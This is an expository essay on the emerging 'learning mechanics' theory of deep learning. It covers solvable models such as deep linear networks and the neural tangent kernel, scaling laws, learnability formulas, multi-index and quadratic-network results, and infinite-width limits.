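# A Scientific Theory of Deep Learning from Empirical Laws, Limiting Models and Cheap Measurements

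## The proposal and the background it needs

Deep learning is a method of building software by adjusting a large mathematical function, called a neural network, until it gives good answers on a set of examples. It is used in systems that translate languages, write code and generate images. The people who train these networks can write down every step of the procedure, but they have no accepted theory of why it works so well, and they settle many of its details by experience and trial and error.

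In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and twelve colleagues argued in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is emerging. They describe a body of research, which they call learning mechanics, that treats the training of a network much as physics treats a moving body or a gas. Its practitioners look for simple laws in measurements, derive them from models simple enough to solve, and check the results on real networks. Following the argument requires some vocabulary, mostly about what happens during training.

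### Training a network

A neural network is a function f(x; θ). Here x is the input, say the pixel values of a photograph, and θ is the full list of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The network computes its output in layers. In the simplest design, which Zdeborová (2020), in *Understanding deep learning is also a job for physicists*, sets out for newcomers, each layer multiplies the output of the layer before it by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed non-linear function φ to every resulting number:

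hₖ = φ(Wₖ hₖ₋₁), starting from h₀ = x.

A common choice of φ leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without φ, the layers would reduce to multiplication by a single matrix, and the network could compute only linear functions of its input. Depth is the number of layers. Width is the number of entries in hₖ, and each entry is a neuron. "Activation" can mean either the function φ or the values hₖ that a particular input produces. The values in a middle layer are the network's representation of that input. After training, two photographs of cats may have similar representations even though their pixels have little in common.

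Training needs examples with right answers, pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) such as a photograph and its label. For a language model, the right answer is usually the next piece of the text. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. The training loss L(θ) is the average loss over the training examples, and the test loss is the average over examples not used in training. A network generalizes when it does well on examples it wasn't trained on. This is the goal of training, because a lookup table could reach zero training loss and still be useless on a new photograph.

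Training starts from random parameters and repeats one small step, the gradient descent update:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ).

The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the minus sign moves the parameters toward lower loss. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. If η is very small, training takes too long, and if it is very large, each step overshoots and the loss can grow. Computing the full gradient on a big dataset at every step is too slow, so in practice engineers estimate it from a small random sample of examples, called a batch. This is stochastic gradient descent, and the number of examples in a batch is the batch size. Learning rate, batch size, width and depth are all hyperparameters, which engineers must choose before training starts, and a bad choice can waste an expensive run.

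Modern networks tend to have a great many parameters. A small network that sorts images of 28 by 28 pixels into ten classes, using one hidden layer of width 1,000, has 784 × 1,000 weights in its first layer and 1,000 × 10 in its second, for a total of 794,000. If it trains on 60,000 images, it has about thirteen weights per image. Such a network is overparameterized, meaning it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training examples exactly. Large networks often generalize well, even though an older statistical intuition held that a model like this would fit the accidents of its training data and fail on anything new. Classical learning theory does not explain why they generalize.

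In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman listed the puzzle as an open problem, along with the question of how many parameters such a network effectively has. Zdeborová found both still open twenty-five years later. In *Deep learning*, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin conjecture that surplus parameters make it easy for gradient methods to find a perfect fit, and that these methods also tend to find well-behaved solutions although nothing explicitly requires them to.

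When parameters far outnumber the constraints that the data impose, a vast number of settings of θ reach nearly zero training loss but give different predictions on new inputs. The training loss alone does not determine which of these settings a run reaches. That depends on where the parameters started and how they moved, which is why so much of the theory concerns the path of training.

### What Simon and colleagues claim

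The central claim of Simon and colleagues is that a scientific theory of deep learning is already emerging. Such a theory would characterize the important properties and statistics of the training process, the hidden representations, the final weights and the network's performance. They do not claim to have this theory yet, but they argue that five bodies of work together look like the early stages of a mechanics.

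Some of the evidence comes from solvable models, which are simplified learning systems whose training a theorist can calculate exactly. Removing φ from every layer leaves a network that can compute only linear functions, but its weights still change in a complicated way during training because the weight matrices multiply one another. For suitable starting weights and data, theorists have solved the equations for this training completely, and the solutions show that the network learns the strongest patterns in the data first and the weaker ones later.

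Other theorists study limiting cases. As a network's width goes to infinity, individual neurons stop mattering and theorists need only track the population as a whole. Similarly, physicists derive the ideal gas law for infinitely many particles, and it describes the air in a real room. This work rests on a belief that Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, which holds that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations of infinite ones. They concede that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it. They say that a benefit of finite size that no other method could supply would refute it.

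Empirical laws are simple relations between measured quantities that hold across many networks. The best known are the scaling laws. Within a family of networks, test loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of computation. Kepler's and Ohm's laws also began as regularities in data and were explained later.

Other work tries to separate the effects of hyperparameters from each other and from everything else in training. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size while halving the number of steps often leaves the course of training almost unchanged, so the learning rate and batch size behave partly like a single setting. Simon and colleagues compare this to the Reynolds number in fluid mechanics, which combines a pipe's diameter with the fluid's speed, density and viscosity and can be used to predict whether the flow will be turbulent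 without solving for the flow.

The last kind of evidence is universality. Networks with different designs and training data often end up alike in ways nobody planned. For example, image generators with quite different architectures can turn the same random noise into nearly the same picture. If many systems share a behaviour, its cause should lie in what they have in common, which leaves less to study than any one whole system.

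These five lines of evidence are not equally strong. Solving a toy model shows that the toy is tractable, but showing that a real network behaves the same way takes a separate experiment. The scaling laws describe real networks but lack a derivation. In an interview published by Imbue, the AI company that supported the project, the two lead authors recalled that the list came out of a week's retreat in the Berkshires. The headings began as advice to students, such as to look for toy models and take limits when possible, and only later became lines of evidence. Daniel Kunin said that the paper is not a comprehensive review and that the group picked the approaches it found most promising. The list therefore records what has worked for one school of theorists, and a fair estimate of the odds of success would also have to count the attempts that failed.

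Simon and colleagues find three traits common to this research. It studies the dynamics of training. It tries to predict coarse aggregate statistics, such as the average loss or the largest curvature of the loss surface, rather than individual weights. It also emphasizes falsifiable quantitative predictions, whereas much of earlier learning theory usually produced theorems and treated experiments as optional.

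The paper's authors want a mature learning mechanics to be mathematical and to rest on first-principles calculations that closely match experimental measurements. Like any theory of a complicated system, it will need approximations and assumptions, which they want to be well tested. They hope it will eventually have broad impact across the practice of machine learning, but they expect other levels of description to remain necessary. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability (the effort to reverse-engineer trained networks into mechanisms that people can understand) to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. Jamie Simon told Imbue that there was no dogmatic reason to expect a physics of deep learning any more than a pharmacology of it, but he thinks natural questions about these systems keep leading back to an underlying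 quantitative problem.

### Why the obstacle is complexity

The proposal starts from the premise that neural networks are hard to understand mainly because they are complex, not because they are opaque, although people often describe them as black boxes. Their law of motion is the update rule given earlier, which a programmer wrote, whereas early physicists had to infer the laws of motion from watching things move. An experimenter can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value, compute any statistic from them, change one ingredient and run the experiment again. Simon, who took his doctorate at a Berkeley centre full of neuroscientists, contrasts this with the study of the brain, where theorists can write down as many models as they like but can measure very little.

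The known ingredients are hard to analyze once they interact. The equations are non-linear, and there may be hundreds of billions of parameters, each affecting the others. The results also depend in subtle ways on the hyperparameters. Researchers can inspect any training example, but they have no usable mathematical description of what photographs or English sentences have in common. Such a description must matter because, as Zdeborová points out, learning even a simple network is computationally prohibitive on worst-case data. Natural data must therefore have some structure that makes the task feasible.

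The transparency is also available mainly to whoever runs the training. Outsiders cannot record the gradients of a commercial model whose weights are secret, so most of this science is done on small networks or openly released ones. Researchers who can measure everything still have to work out which quantities to measure. Simon and colleagues admit that most aggregate quantities follow no simple law, or appear not to until someone plots them against the right variable.

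### Working from above and from below

Simon and colleagues distinguish top-down theory, which works from observed regularities toward their causes, from bottom-up theory, which works from mathematics toward predictions. The hope is that the two meet, and in a few places they have. For example, experimenters measured the sharpness of the loss surface, which is the curvature in its most steeply curved direction, and found that under full-batch gradient descent it rises and then hovers near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Theorists already knew that on a simple bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent becomes unstable when the curvature exceeds exactly 2/η. A model solvable on paper therefore explained the level of the plateau, and later work has tried to explain why real networks stay there instead of diverging.

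Theory has also guided practice. Calculations for networks of infinite width showed how the learning rate and initial weights should change with width so that the representations keep changing during training. The resulting rule, called the maximal update parameterization or μP, can be tested on ordinary networks, and it lets engineers tune hyperparameters on a small network and reuse them on a large one. Simon compares this to testing a model of a bridge before building the bridge, which works only if one knows how strength changes with size. The measured curves for scaling laws are excellent, but nobody can yet reliably calculate their exponents in advance for realistic networks and data.

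A quantity that passes such tests can become a diagnostic, meaning something measured during or after training to predict an outcome or show what to change. Simon and colleagues supply part of the case for diagnostics. They stress that networks are easy to measure and that experiments are quick and need few resources, and their first piece of advice to newcomers is to run experiments often. They also list theory already in use, including hyperparameter scaling and theoretically motivated optimizers. But the practice of adjusting a training run based on a few measurements that take little compute draws on a wider literature, much of it by people whose main concern was to keep their runs from failing.

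### Earlier calls for a science

Researchers wanted an experimental science of learning machines long before deep learning succeeded. Langley (1988), in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science*, an editorial for the journal *Machine Learning*, argued that most learning algorithms were too complex for formal analysis and that the field would have to rely on experiments. He thought the field was lucky because researchers control the algorithm and, if they use artificial data, the environment, so he placed machine learning closer to physics and chemistry than to sociology. He wanted experimenters to vary one factor across many runs, remove components to see what each contributed, and ideally find empirical laws that would help theorists, goals that are worded almost the same way in the current programme.

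By 2017 deep learning had taken over much of machine learning, and Ali Rahimi of Google used an award lecture at the NIPS conference to compare current practice to alchemy. He could tolerate alchemy in photo-sharing services, but objected to it in a technology on which society had come to depend. He and several colleagues later proposed deleting the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works, and running basic sanity tests on its results, as Live Science reported in *Google AI Expert*. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, called the comparison to alchemy insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He replied that understanding is a good thing, but that in the history of technology the working device has nearly always come before its theory. He is right about the history, but it gives no reason to expect that a theory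 will not follow.

In 2020 the journal PNAS ran a set of articles on the subject, which Baraniuk, Donoho and Gavish (2020) introduced in *The science of deep learning*. They described how networks built by trial and error, which had long resisted analysis, beat analysable methods by wide margins in public contests, and they invited theorists to explain the paradoxes of the decade. Their example of an analysable method that lost was kernel methods, which make predictions by comparing a new input with known examples through a fixed measure of similarity. Kernel methods are nevertheless now one of the two main solvable models of learning mechanics, because certain very wide networks train exactly as if they were kernel methods.

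Zdeborová, a physicist, wrote the most direct forerunner of the 2026 paper. She saw a field divided between mathematicians who insisted on full rigour and engineers who wanted a lower test error, with few people running experiments just to understand what was happening. She argued that physicists have a tradition of doing this. They design experiments to expose unexpected but reproducible behaviour, and explain it with models that leave out nearly everything. The Ising model, for example, omits the quantum mechanics of magnetism and the details of every actual material, yet it explains how a magnet loses its magnetism when heated. Physicists had been modelling learning machines for more than three decades, but the early models had at most two layers and structureless data, and did not solve for gradient-based training. Zdeborová held that a theory has to deal with the architecture, the algorithm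 and the structure of the data together. Simon and colleagues say that this community of physicists largely shaped their view, and they add mostly results to the earlier appeals.

### Predicting, intervening and designing

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, offer a ranking for judging whether such a science is making progress. They complain that AI developers "fix it in post", as film-makers do when they leave a problem on the set for the editors to repair. For example, when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 answered the prompt "CEO" mostly with white men, the company quietly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This changed the pictures but not the model. Biderman and colleagues want researchers to ask how training produced the behaviour.

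The proposal sets out three abilities in order of difficulty. Prediction, the easiest, means forecasting a property of a model from its training setup before the run ends, and preferably before it begins. Intervention is harder and means noticing that a run is heading towards a bad outcome and redirecting it in time. Design is the hardest and means choosing the properties a model should have, then constructing a training procedure that reliably produces them. The abstracts differ slightly on how much to hope for from design. In the conference's abstract for *Position*, the procedures "guarantee" the desired properties, while in the full paper's abstract they produce them "more reliably".

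Predicting loss is routine, and laboratories use scaling laws to plan training runs and catch faulty ones early. Most other properties cannot be predicted so routinely. Memorization, in which a model stores passages of its training text word for word, is one of the better understood. Researchers guessed in advance that a model would be more likely to memorize text it saw late in training. Their first experiments found no effect of order, but later ones with better methods did. Still, nobody can tell which passages a large model will memorize without training it. Training a model to have a chosen property is even harder than predicting one. For example, no known training method makes an image generator show women in each profession at the rate that labour statistics report, not even setting the share of women in the training images to that rate.

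Biderman and colleagues add that these abilities are signs of understanding, and that the goal is still to explain why training produces the results it does. A curve fitted to past runs can predict results without explaining them. This warning applies to their own best example, since scaling laws are currently fitted curves.

Biderman and colleagues' paper also bears on two assumptions that learning mechanics inherits. The first is Langley's, that researchers with full control over the algorithm and data would rarely need to repeat a run. The paper collects evidence that even high-level findings can change with the random seed, the number that fixes a network's initial weights and the order of its data. Researchers who average over seeds treat these differences as noise, perhaps without realizing it. The second assumption is that aggregate statistics capture what matters. The paper cites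 work in which a smooth curve of average loss hid a series of abrupt gains in particular skills. The gains appeared only when the experimenters split the loss by type of example, so a theory could predict the average loss perfectly without predicting any of them.

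## Models of learning that can be solved exactly

Even networks simple enough to solve on paper can gain particular skills abruptly while their average loss falls smoothly. An ordinary network f(x; θ) is hard to solve because its output is non-linear in both the input x and the parameters θ. Theorists get exact answers by removing one of these non-linearities. They can delete the activation function φ from every layer, which gives a deep linear network, linear in x but still non-linear in θ. Or they can keep φ and replace the network with its linear approximation around the initial parameters, which gives a linearized network, linear in θ but still non-linear in x.

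A deep linear network learns representations during training, as real networks do, but it can compute only linear functions. A linearized network can fit very complicated functions, but its representations do not change during training.

### Deep linear networks

A linear network with two layers computes W₂W₁x. The second layer adds nothing to what the network can express, but it changes how the network learns. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) notes in its summary of this literature that a hidden layer makes the training problem non-convex (the loss surface is no longer a simple bowl) and that depth biases training towards low-rank maps, which combine only a few patterns.

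Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training dynamics of such a network. They assumed whitened inputs, whose components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Gradient descent then learns only from the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes, each of which pairs one pattern in the inputs with one pattern in the outputs. A mode's strength s measures how strongly its two patterns are correlated. In a table of animals and their features, one mode might pair the birds with wings and feathers.

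The initial weights must be small and meet two further conditions. They must be aligned, so that each mode has its own direction in the hidden layer and does not disturb the others, and balanced, so that a mode has the same weight in both layers. Call those two weights p and q. The network's own version of the mode then has strength a = pq, and the squared error in that mode is (s − pq)²/2. With very small steps, gradient descent becomes a pair of differential equations, in which time t counts updates multiplied by the learning rate:

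dp/dt = q(s − pq), dq/dt = p(s − pq).

Since p and q start equal, they stay equal, and the product rule gives

da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a) = 2a(s − a).

This is the logistic equation, which ecologists use for a population growing towards the limit of its habitat. From its initial value a₀, the strength a grows exponentially at rate 2s and then levels off at s:

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st)).

It reaches half of s when the second term in the denominator equals 1, which happens at t = ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s).

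If two modes with strengths 4 and 1 both start at a₀ = 0.01, the strong one reaches half its final strength at time ln(399)/8, or about 0.75, and the weak one at ln(99)/2, or about 2.30. When the strong mode is halfway, the weak one has reached only about 4 per cent of its final strength. The network learns stronger modes first, and each one rather suddenly, so the loss drops steeply, stays almost level for a while, and drops again.

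Depth makes the network learn stronger modes first. A single-layer network on the same whitened data obeys da/dt = s − a, so starting from zero, every mode reaches half strength at t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, regardless of its strength. With two layers, the factor a on the right-hand side keeps growth slow while a is small, and stronger modes leave this slow phase sooner. If the hidden layer can represent only N modes, the network ends training with the N strongest. All other fixed points of the dynamics are saddles, where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some direction.

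Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 inputs with 1,000 features each, generated by randomly passing features down a five-level family tree. They tracked seven modes in a simulated linear network and in a network whose activation function was tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve. Both started from small random weights, which are not aligned, so the modes interfered with one another at first and learning lagged somewhat behind the formula. The measured curves still followed the predicted ones reasonably well. The linear network's results suggest that the formula can be roughly accurate without exact alignment. The agreement for the tanh network is weaker evidence than it looks, because tanh is almost a straight line near zero and small initial weights keep the network there early in training. Saxe and colleagues warned that the match probably depended on the task and that the formula should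 lose accuracy once a network enters its non-linear range.

Their model also predicted that the number of updates needed should approach a finite limit as layers are added, provided the initial strength of each mode is not too small and the learning rate shrinks in proportion to one over the depth. They trained linear networks of 3 to 100 layers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tried twenty learning rates at each depth. As depth increased, the learning times levelled off and the best learning rates fell, as predicted. Networks that started from random orthogonal matrices, which rotate their input without stretching it, also learned equally fast at every depth, while deeper networks learned more slowly with the usual random Gaussian weights. The simplified model therefore led to a practical method for setting initial weights, though these timing tests used only linear networks.

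### The same order in non-linear networks

Experimenters have since looked for the same order where the formula doesn't apply. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recounts work by Kalimeris and colleagues, who found that a linear classifier could account for most of what a non-linear network had learned early in training, and that the network learned more complex functions later. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) surveys other experiments, which found that networks often fit slowly varying parts of a function before rapidly varying ones, and that they learn probability distributions of increasing complexity as training continues. The survey cautions that these notions of simplicity are not equivalent. A slowly varying function need not be linear, and neither kind need correspond to a large singular value. The experiments therefore support a family of related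 tendencies more than the equation for a.

Children tend to distinguish broad categories, such as plants and animals, before finer ones, such as kinds of bird. Psychologists had long modelled this with non-linear networks, but according to the review *Neural networks* (2023), deep linear networks qualitatively reproduce much of the same development. When the data come from a tree of categories, the broadest splits are the strongest modes, so the network learns them first.

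Simon and colleagues list several features of ordinary training that strengthen the bias, including small initial weights, greater depth, noisier batches and penalties on the size of the weights. They also mention the hypothesis that learning strong components first helps a network separate signal from noise. But the bias can also hurt, because a strong, simple pattern in the training data does not always hold up on new data. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, which *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* also recounts, either of two features of the data could have separated the classes. Networks relied on the one that needed only a straight boundary, even when the more complicated feature separated the classes by a wider margin.

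### Linearized networks and the neural tangent kernel

To linearize a network in its parameters, a theorist keeps the first two terms of its Taylor expansion around the initial parameters θ₀:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

Here ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how much the output at x would change in response to a small change in each parameter. It can be a complicated function of x because it comes from the full non-linear network, but it does not change during training.

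Suppose the loss is half the sum of squared errors over the training examples. Gradient descent with small steps then moves the parameters by

dθ/dt = −Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

The effect on the prediction at any input x follows from multiplying by ∇f(x; θ₀):

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀).

The function K is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. It measures how similarly the predictions at two inputs depend on the parameters. An error on a training example xᵢ shifts the prediction at x in proportion to K(x, xᵢ). The parameters no longer appear, leaving a linear differential equation for the predictions.

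The NTK of a real network changes during training because the gradients depend on θ. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, defined the kernel and proved that it stays constant in the limit of infinite layer width, given a particular scaling of the weights. The kernel can also stay nearly constant in networks of ordinary width. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning, which trains an existing language model a little further on new data, is nearly linear in the parameters.

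Because the equation is linear, theorists can write down where training ends. If the network's output starts at zero, the final predictor is

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + δI)⁻¹y.

The vector k(x) holds the similarities between x and each training input, K is now the matrix of similarities among the training inputs, y lists the training answers, and I is the identity matrix. This is kernel ridge regression, an established statistical method. The ridge δ sets how strongly moving the parameters away from θ₀ is penalized. Training to the end without this penalty corresponds to δ = 0, and stopping early has nearly the same effect as a positive ridge.

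The kernel can also be written as a sum of modes, K(x, x′) = Σᵢ λᵢφᵢ(x)φᵢ(x′), where the functions φᵢ (unrelated to the activation function φ) are orthogonal over the data distribution and the eigenvalues λᵢ are their weights. Jacot and colleagues showed that the error in a mode with eigenvalue λ shrinks like e^(−λt), so the network learns the modes with large eigenvalues first. A deep linear network learns its modes in a similar order, but that order depends on the task, because s measures how strongly inputs are associated with outputs. In the linearized network, λ depends on the architecture and the inputs but not on the labels.

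### Predicting the test error

Theorists also have a formula for how well kernel ridge regression does on new inputs, which a theory of the training path alone does not provide. The formula goes back to studies around 2000, and *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) presents it in an unusually readable form. Simon also led the 2026 proposal for learning mechanics.

Their central quantity is the learnability of a mode: the average share of φᵢ that the method recovers from n examples when φᵢ itself is the target. It is

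Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), where κ solves n = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ.

The number κ works as a threshold. Modes with λᵢ far above κ have learnability near 1, and modes far below it have learnability near 0. More examples lower κ and bring more modes within reach. When the target contains an amount vᵢ of each mode and the labels carry noise of variance ε², the expected squared error on new examples is

E = E₀(Σᵢ(1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + ε²), where E₀ = n/(n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²).

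The factor E₀ is always greater than 1 and accounts for overfitting.

With no ridge, the equation for κ implies that the learnabilities add up to n. Simon, Dickens and colleagues proved this conservation law exactly for any kernel and any complete set of orthogonal functions. Each example adds one unit of learnability, and the kernel determines only how the total is divided among the functions, so no kernel can learn every function well. The error formula is less firmly established because its derivation replaces the real features of the data with random Gaussian ones of the same mean and covariance. Experiments support this replacement, but their paper does not prove that it is valid.

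A small example shows how the division works, though the formula is meant for large problems. Suppose there are four modes with eigenvalue 1, two training examples, and no ridge or noise. Then 4/(1 + κ) = 2, so κ = 1 and each mode has learnability 1/2. The formula gives E₀ = 2 and an error of 0.5 for a target made of any one mode, where 1 is the error of always predicting zero. This makes sense because a kernel with four equal eigenvalues on four possible inputs is a lookup table. It outputs the correct values for the two inputs it was trained on and zero for the other two.

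If one eigenvalue is raised from 1 to 6, the equation for κ becomes 6/(6 + κ) + 3/(1 + κ) = 2, which gives κ = 1.5. The favoured mode now has learnability 0.8 and the others have 0.4 each, still adding up to 2. If the target is the favoured mode, the error falls from 0.5 to about 0.09. If it is one of the others, the error rises to about 0.82. With a single example, the error on such a target would be about 1.10, which is worse than predicting zero without any data, because the method fits the weak mode's signal with the favoured mode.

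Simon, Dickens and colleagues compared the predictions with kernel regression and with trained networks that had four hidden layers of width 500. The targets included functions on a circle, a sphere and a hypercube, and two-class problems from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The predicted learnabilities and errors agreed well with the measurements in every case, and the agreement held in one experiment even when they narrowed the network to 20 neurons per layer. The researchers did not test larger datasets, partly because the kernels take a lot of computation. They cited others who had found excellent agreement using kernels taken from image-recognition networks. That result confirms the formula for kernel regression at a larger scale, but it does not show that the image networks themselves train like kernel methods.

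### Where both models fail

The formula for a deep linear network requires whitened inputs and special initial weights, and the network can compute only linear functions, however long it is trained. The linearized network has a convex loss surface, so it cannot explain how gradient descent works on a non-convex one. More seriously, its features are fixed. Simon and colleagues concede that the linearized model often predicts that learning needs many more examples than real networks use.

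The conservation law shows why. Suppose inputs have 100 components and are spread evenly over all directions, and the target is a quadratic function of a single hidden direction, so only 100 numbers are unknown. But the NTK of a fully connected network treats all directions alike, so it must divide its learnability equally among the 5,049 independent, purely quadratic functions of 100 variables. With 500 examples, the target's learnability is at most about 0.1, and its error is at least 0.81. A network that can change its features could find the hidden direction and ignore the rest.

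### Networks that look for a few directions

Theorists now study tasks of this kind under the name of multi-index models, in which the answer depends on the input only through a few directions:

y = g(u₁·x, …, u_r·x), with r much smaller than the number d of input components.

A single-index model has one direction. *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) describes multi-index models as a template for feature learning, which here means finding the r directions. About rd numbers are unknown, and a brute-force search would need a number of examples roughly proportional to d. But that search would take far too long to run, so the practical question is how many examples a fast method needs.

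Gradient descent has the most difficulty at the start, because in high dimension d a random initial direction is nearly perpendicular to the hidden one, with an overlap of about 1/√d. The useful part of the gradient is proportional to that overlap raised to the power l − 1, where l, the information exponent, is the degree of the lowest term in the expansion of g in Hermite polynomials, the natural polynomials for Gaussian inputs. Stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once needs on the order of d examples if l is 1, about d log d if l is 2, and about d^(l−1) for larger l. The function g(z) = z³ − 3z has l = 3, so learning it with 1,000 input components takes on the order of a million examples.

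This limit comes from the method rather than the task. Transforming the labels before fitting them can lower the exponent, and the lowest value it can reach is the generative exponent k. In *The Generative Leap*, Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025) extended the idea from one direction to several. They proved that a broad class of fast algorithms needs on the order of d^(k/2) examples, or d if that is larger, and gave an algorithm that succeeds with that many. For polynomials and ReLU networks, which replace negative values with zero, k is at most 2. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the cubic above therefore needs thousands of examples rather than a million.

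The algorithm of Damian and colleagues is special-purpose. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) proves that neural networks themselves need only a number of examples proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors. Its experiments measured the exponent α in n = d^α, where n is the number of examples needed to reach a given test error. At all three error levels tested, α fell towards 1 as d grew.

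With several hidden directions, the network again learns in steps. Consider g = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₄, where the z's are the input's components along those directions. The first term gives a direct signal about z₁. Once the network has found z₁, the second term gives a signal about z₂, and the third term then gives one about z₄. The order depends on both the size of each term and how complicated it is given what the network has already found. Bruna and Hsu call the reliance on Gaussian inputs a critical drawback of these methods. The theory tolerates small departures from Gaussian inputs, but photographs are not close to Gaussian noise. The sharp results also assume that the number of directions stays fixed as d grows.

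### Networks with quadratic activations

Another group of models allows many directions but simplifies the activation function to squaring. The output of a two-layer network with weight matrix W then depends on W only through S = WᵀW, and is linear in S. Theorists can therefore study S with matrix tools, but training still adjusts W, so learning is non-linear and the features change. In most of this work the target is also a quadratic network, so the student network can in principle match it.

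In *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025) gave the target's directions strengths λⱼ = j^(−α), where α has a new meaning. Their equation of motion is the matrix version of da/dt = 2a(s − a). As before, the network learns each direction abruptly, with direction j learned at time 1/λⱼ in suitable units. With α = 1, the network learns the first direction at time 1 and the tenth at time 10. The loss remaining at time t is the sum of 1/j² over the directions not yet learned, which is roughly proportional to 1/t. The many sudden gains therefore add up to a smooth power law, until the network has no neurons left for further directions. Ben Arous and colleagues proved this for gradient descent on unlimited data and for training that uses each example once, two settings in which the network cannot overfit.

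Networks can overfit only when the training set is fixed. *The Nuclear Route* (Erba, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case for networks at least as wide as the input, trained with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. In terms of S, this is a penalty on the sum of its eigenvalues. It favours matrices with few non-zero eigenvalues, which correspond to networks with few neurons. If the weight decay is matched, the test error is then the same for every width above d, even when the parameters far outnumber the examples.

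The theory also gives sharp thresholds for the number of training examples. Suppose the target has m* neurons, with m* much smaller than d, and the labels have no noise. With very weak weight decay, the trained network does no better than a constant guess until it has m*d/2 examples, and it recovers the target exactly from 3m*d onwards. For 1,000 input components and ten target neurons, the thresholds are about 5,000 and 30,000 examples. A kernel method that treats all quadratic functions alike would need about 500,000. Erba and colleagues ran ordinary gradient descent with 300 input components, and the measured errors matched the predicted curve, even where they were very small.

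Narrower networks are harder to analyse, because limiting the number of neurons limits the rank of S and makes the problem non-convex. *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* (Girardin, Troiani and colleagues, 2026) treats this case with noisy labels and a target whose eigenvalues fall off as i^(−γ). When weight decay is weak, there is a range of widths over which the error has two main sources. A network of width p misses the target's weaker directions, which adds error proportional to p^(1−2γ), and fits some of the noise, which adds error proportional to pd/n. The best width balances the two and grows as (n/d)^(1/(2γ)). For γ = 1.25, if the training set is 32 times as large, the best width is four times as large and the error falls to an eighth.

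Limiting the width therefore has the same effect as weight decay. Either one, if well chosen, makes the error fall at the best rate any method could achieve. Girardin and colleagues found excellent agreement between their theory and simulations with 400 input components, even for a network with a single neuron. Their derivation uses methods from statistical physics that are not rigorous in this setting, and the result has not yet been proved.

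The quadratic models still assume Gaussian inputs and one hidden layer, and any part of the target beyond a quadratic function counts as noise. Girardin and colleagues expect their analysis to extend to attention heads, which language models use to relate words to each other, because these also multiply pairs of linear projections of the input. Simon and colleagues list other solvable models, including some of attention, memory and arithmetic with remainders. Each model captures one part of non-linear learning, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no common framework yet joins them.

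## Infinite-width and infinite-depth limits and the tuning rules they give

The solvable models simplify a network by removing a non-linearity or by choosing special data. Theorists can also keep the whole network and let it grow without limit, hoping that the peculiarities of single neurons will average out. The infinite network's behaviour depends on how the weights and learning rates change as the network grows, and engineers have turned this dependence into a rule for tuning large models.

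### Lazy and rich training

Take a network with one hidden layer and a single output,

f(x) = s Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ · x),

where wᵢ lists the weights into neuron i, aᵢ is the weight from that neuron to the output, and s is a fixed factor. From here on, n is the number of neurons in a hidden layer, not the number of examples. All weights start as independent random numbers with mean zero and a typical size of 1. The n terms of the sum then have random signs and mostly cancel, so the sum is about √n. With s = 1/√n the initial output is about 1, which seems the natural choice. With s = 1/n it is about 1/√n, which is close to zero in a wide network.

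During training the terms stop cancelling. The gradient moves every weight in whichever direction improves the output, so the effects of these moves add up. If each weight moves by δ, each neuron changes the output by about sδ, and all n together change it by about nsδ. Fitting the data requires a change of about 1, so

δ ≈ 1/(ns).

With s = 1/√n, each weight moves by about 1/√n, which is 0.01 at width 10,000, and the hidden activations φ(wᵢ · x) change by a similarly small amount. As n grows, the change in the representations shrinks toward zero, even though the output still changes enough to fit the data. In this lazy regime, the network follows its linear approximation and its neural tangent kernel stays fixed.

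With s = 1/n, each weight moves by about 1 at any width, which is about its initial size. The representations change substantially, so training is in the rich regime. The gradient for each weight is proportional to s, so the learning rate must grow in proportion to n for training to take the same number of steps at every width.

When s = 1/n, the output is an average over neurons. In the infinite-width limit, theorists need to track only the distribution of the pairs (a, w), which obeys a partial differential equation. Physicists call this a mean-field description because each neuron responds only to the average effect of the others. Several groups derived it around 2018 for networks with one hidden layer.

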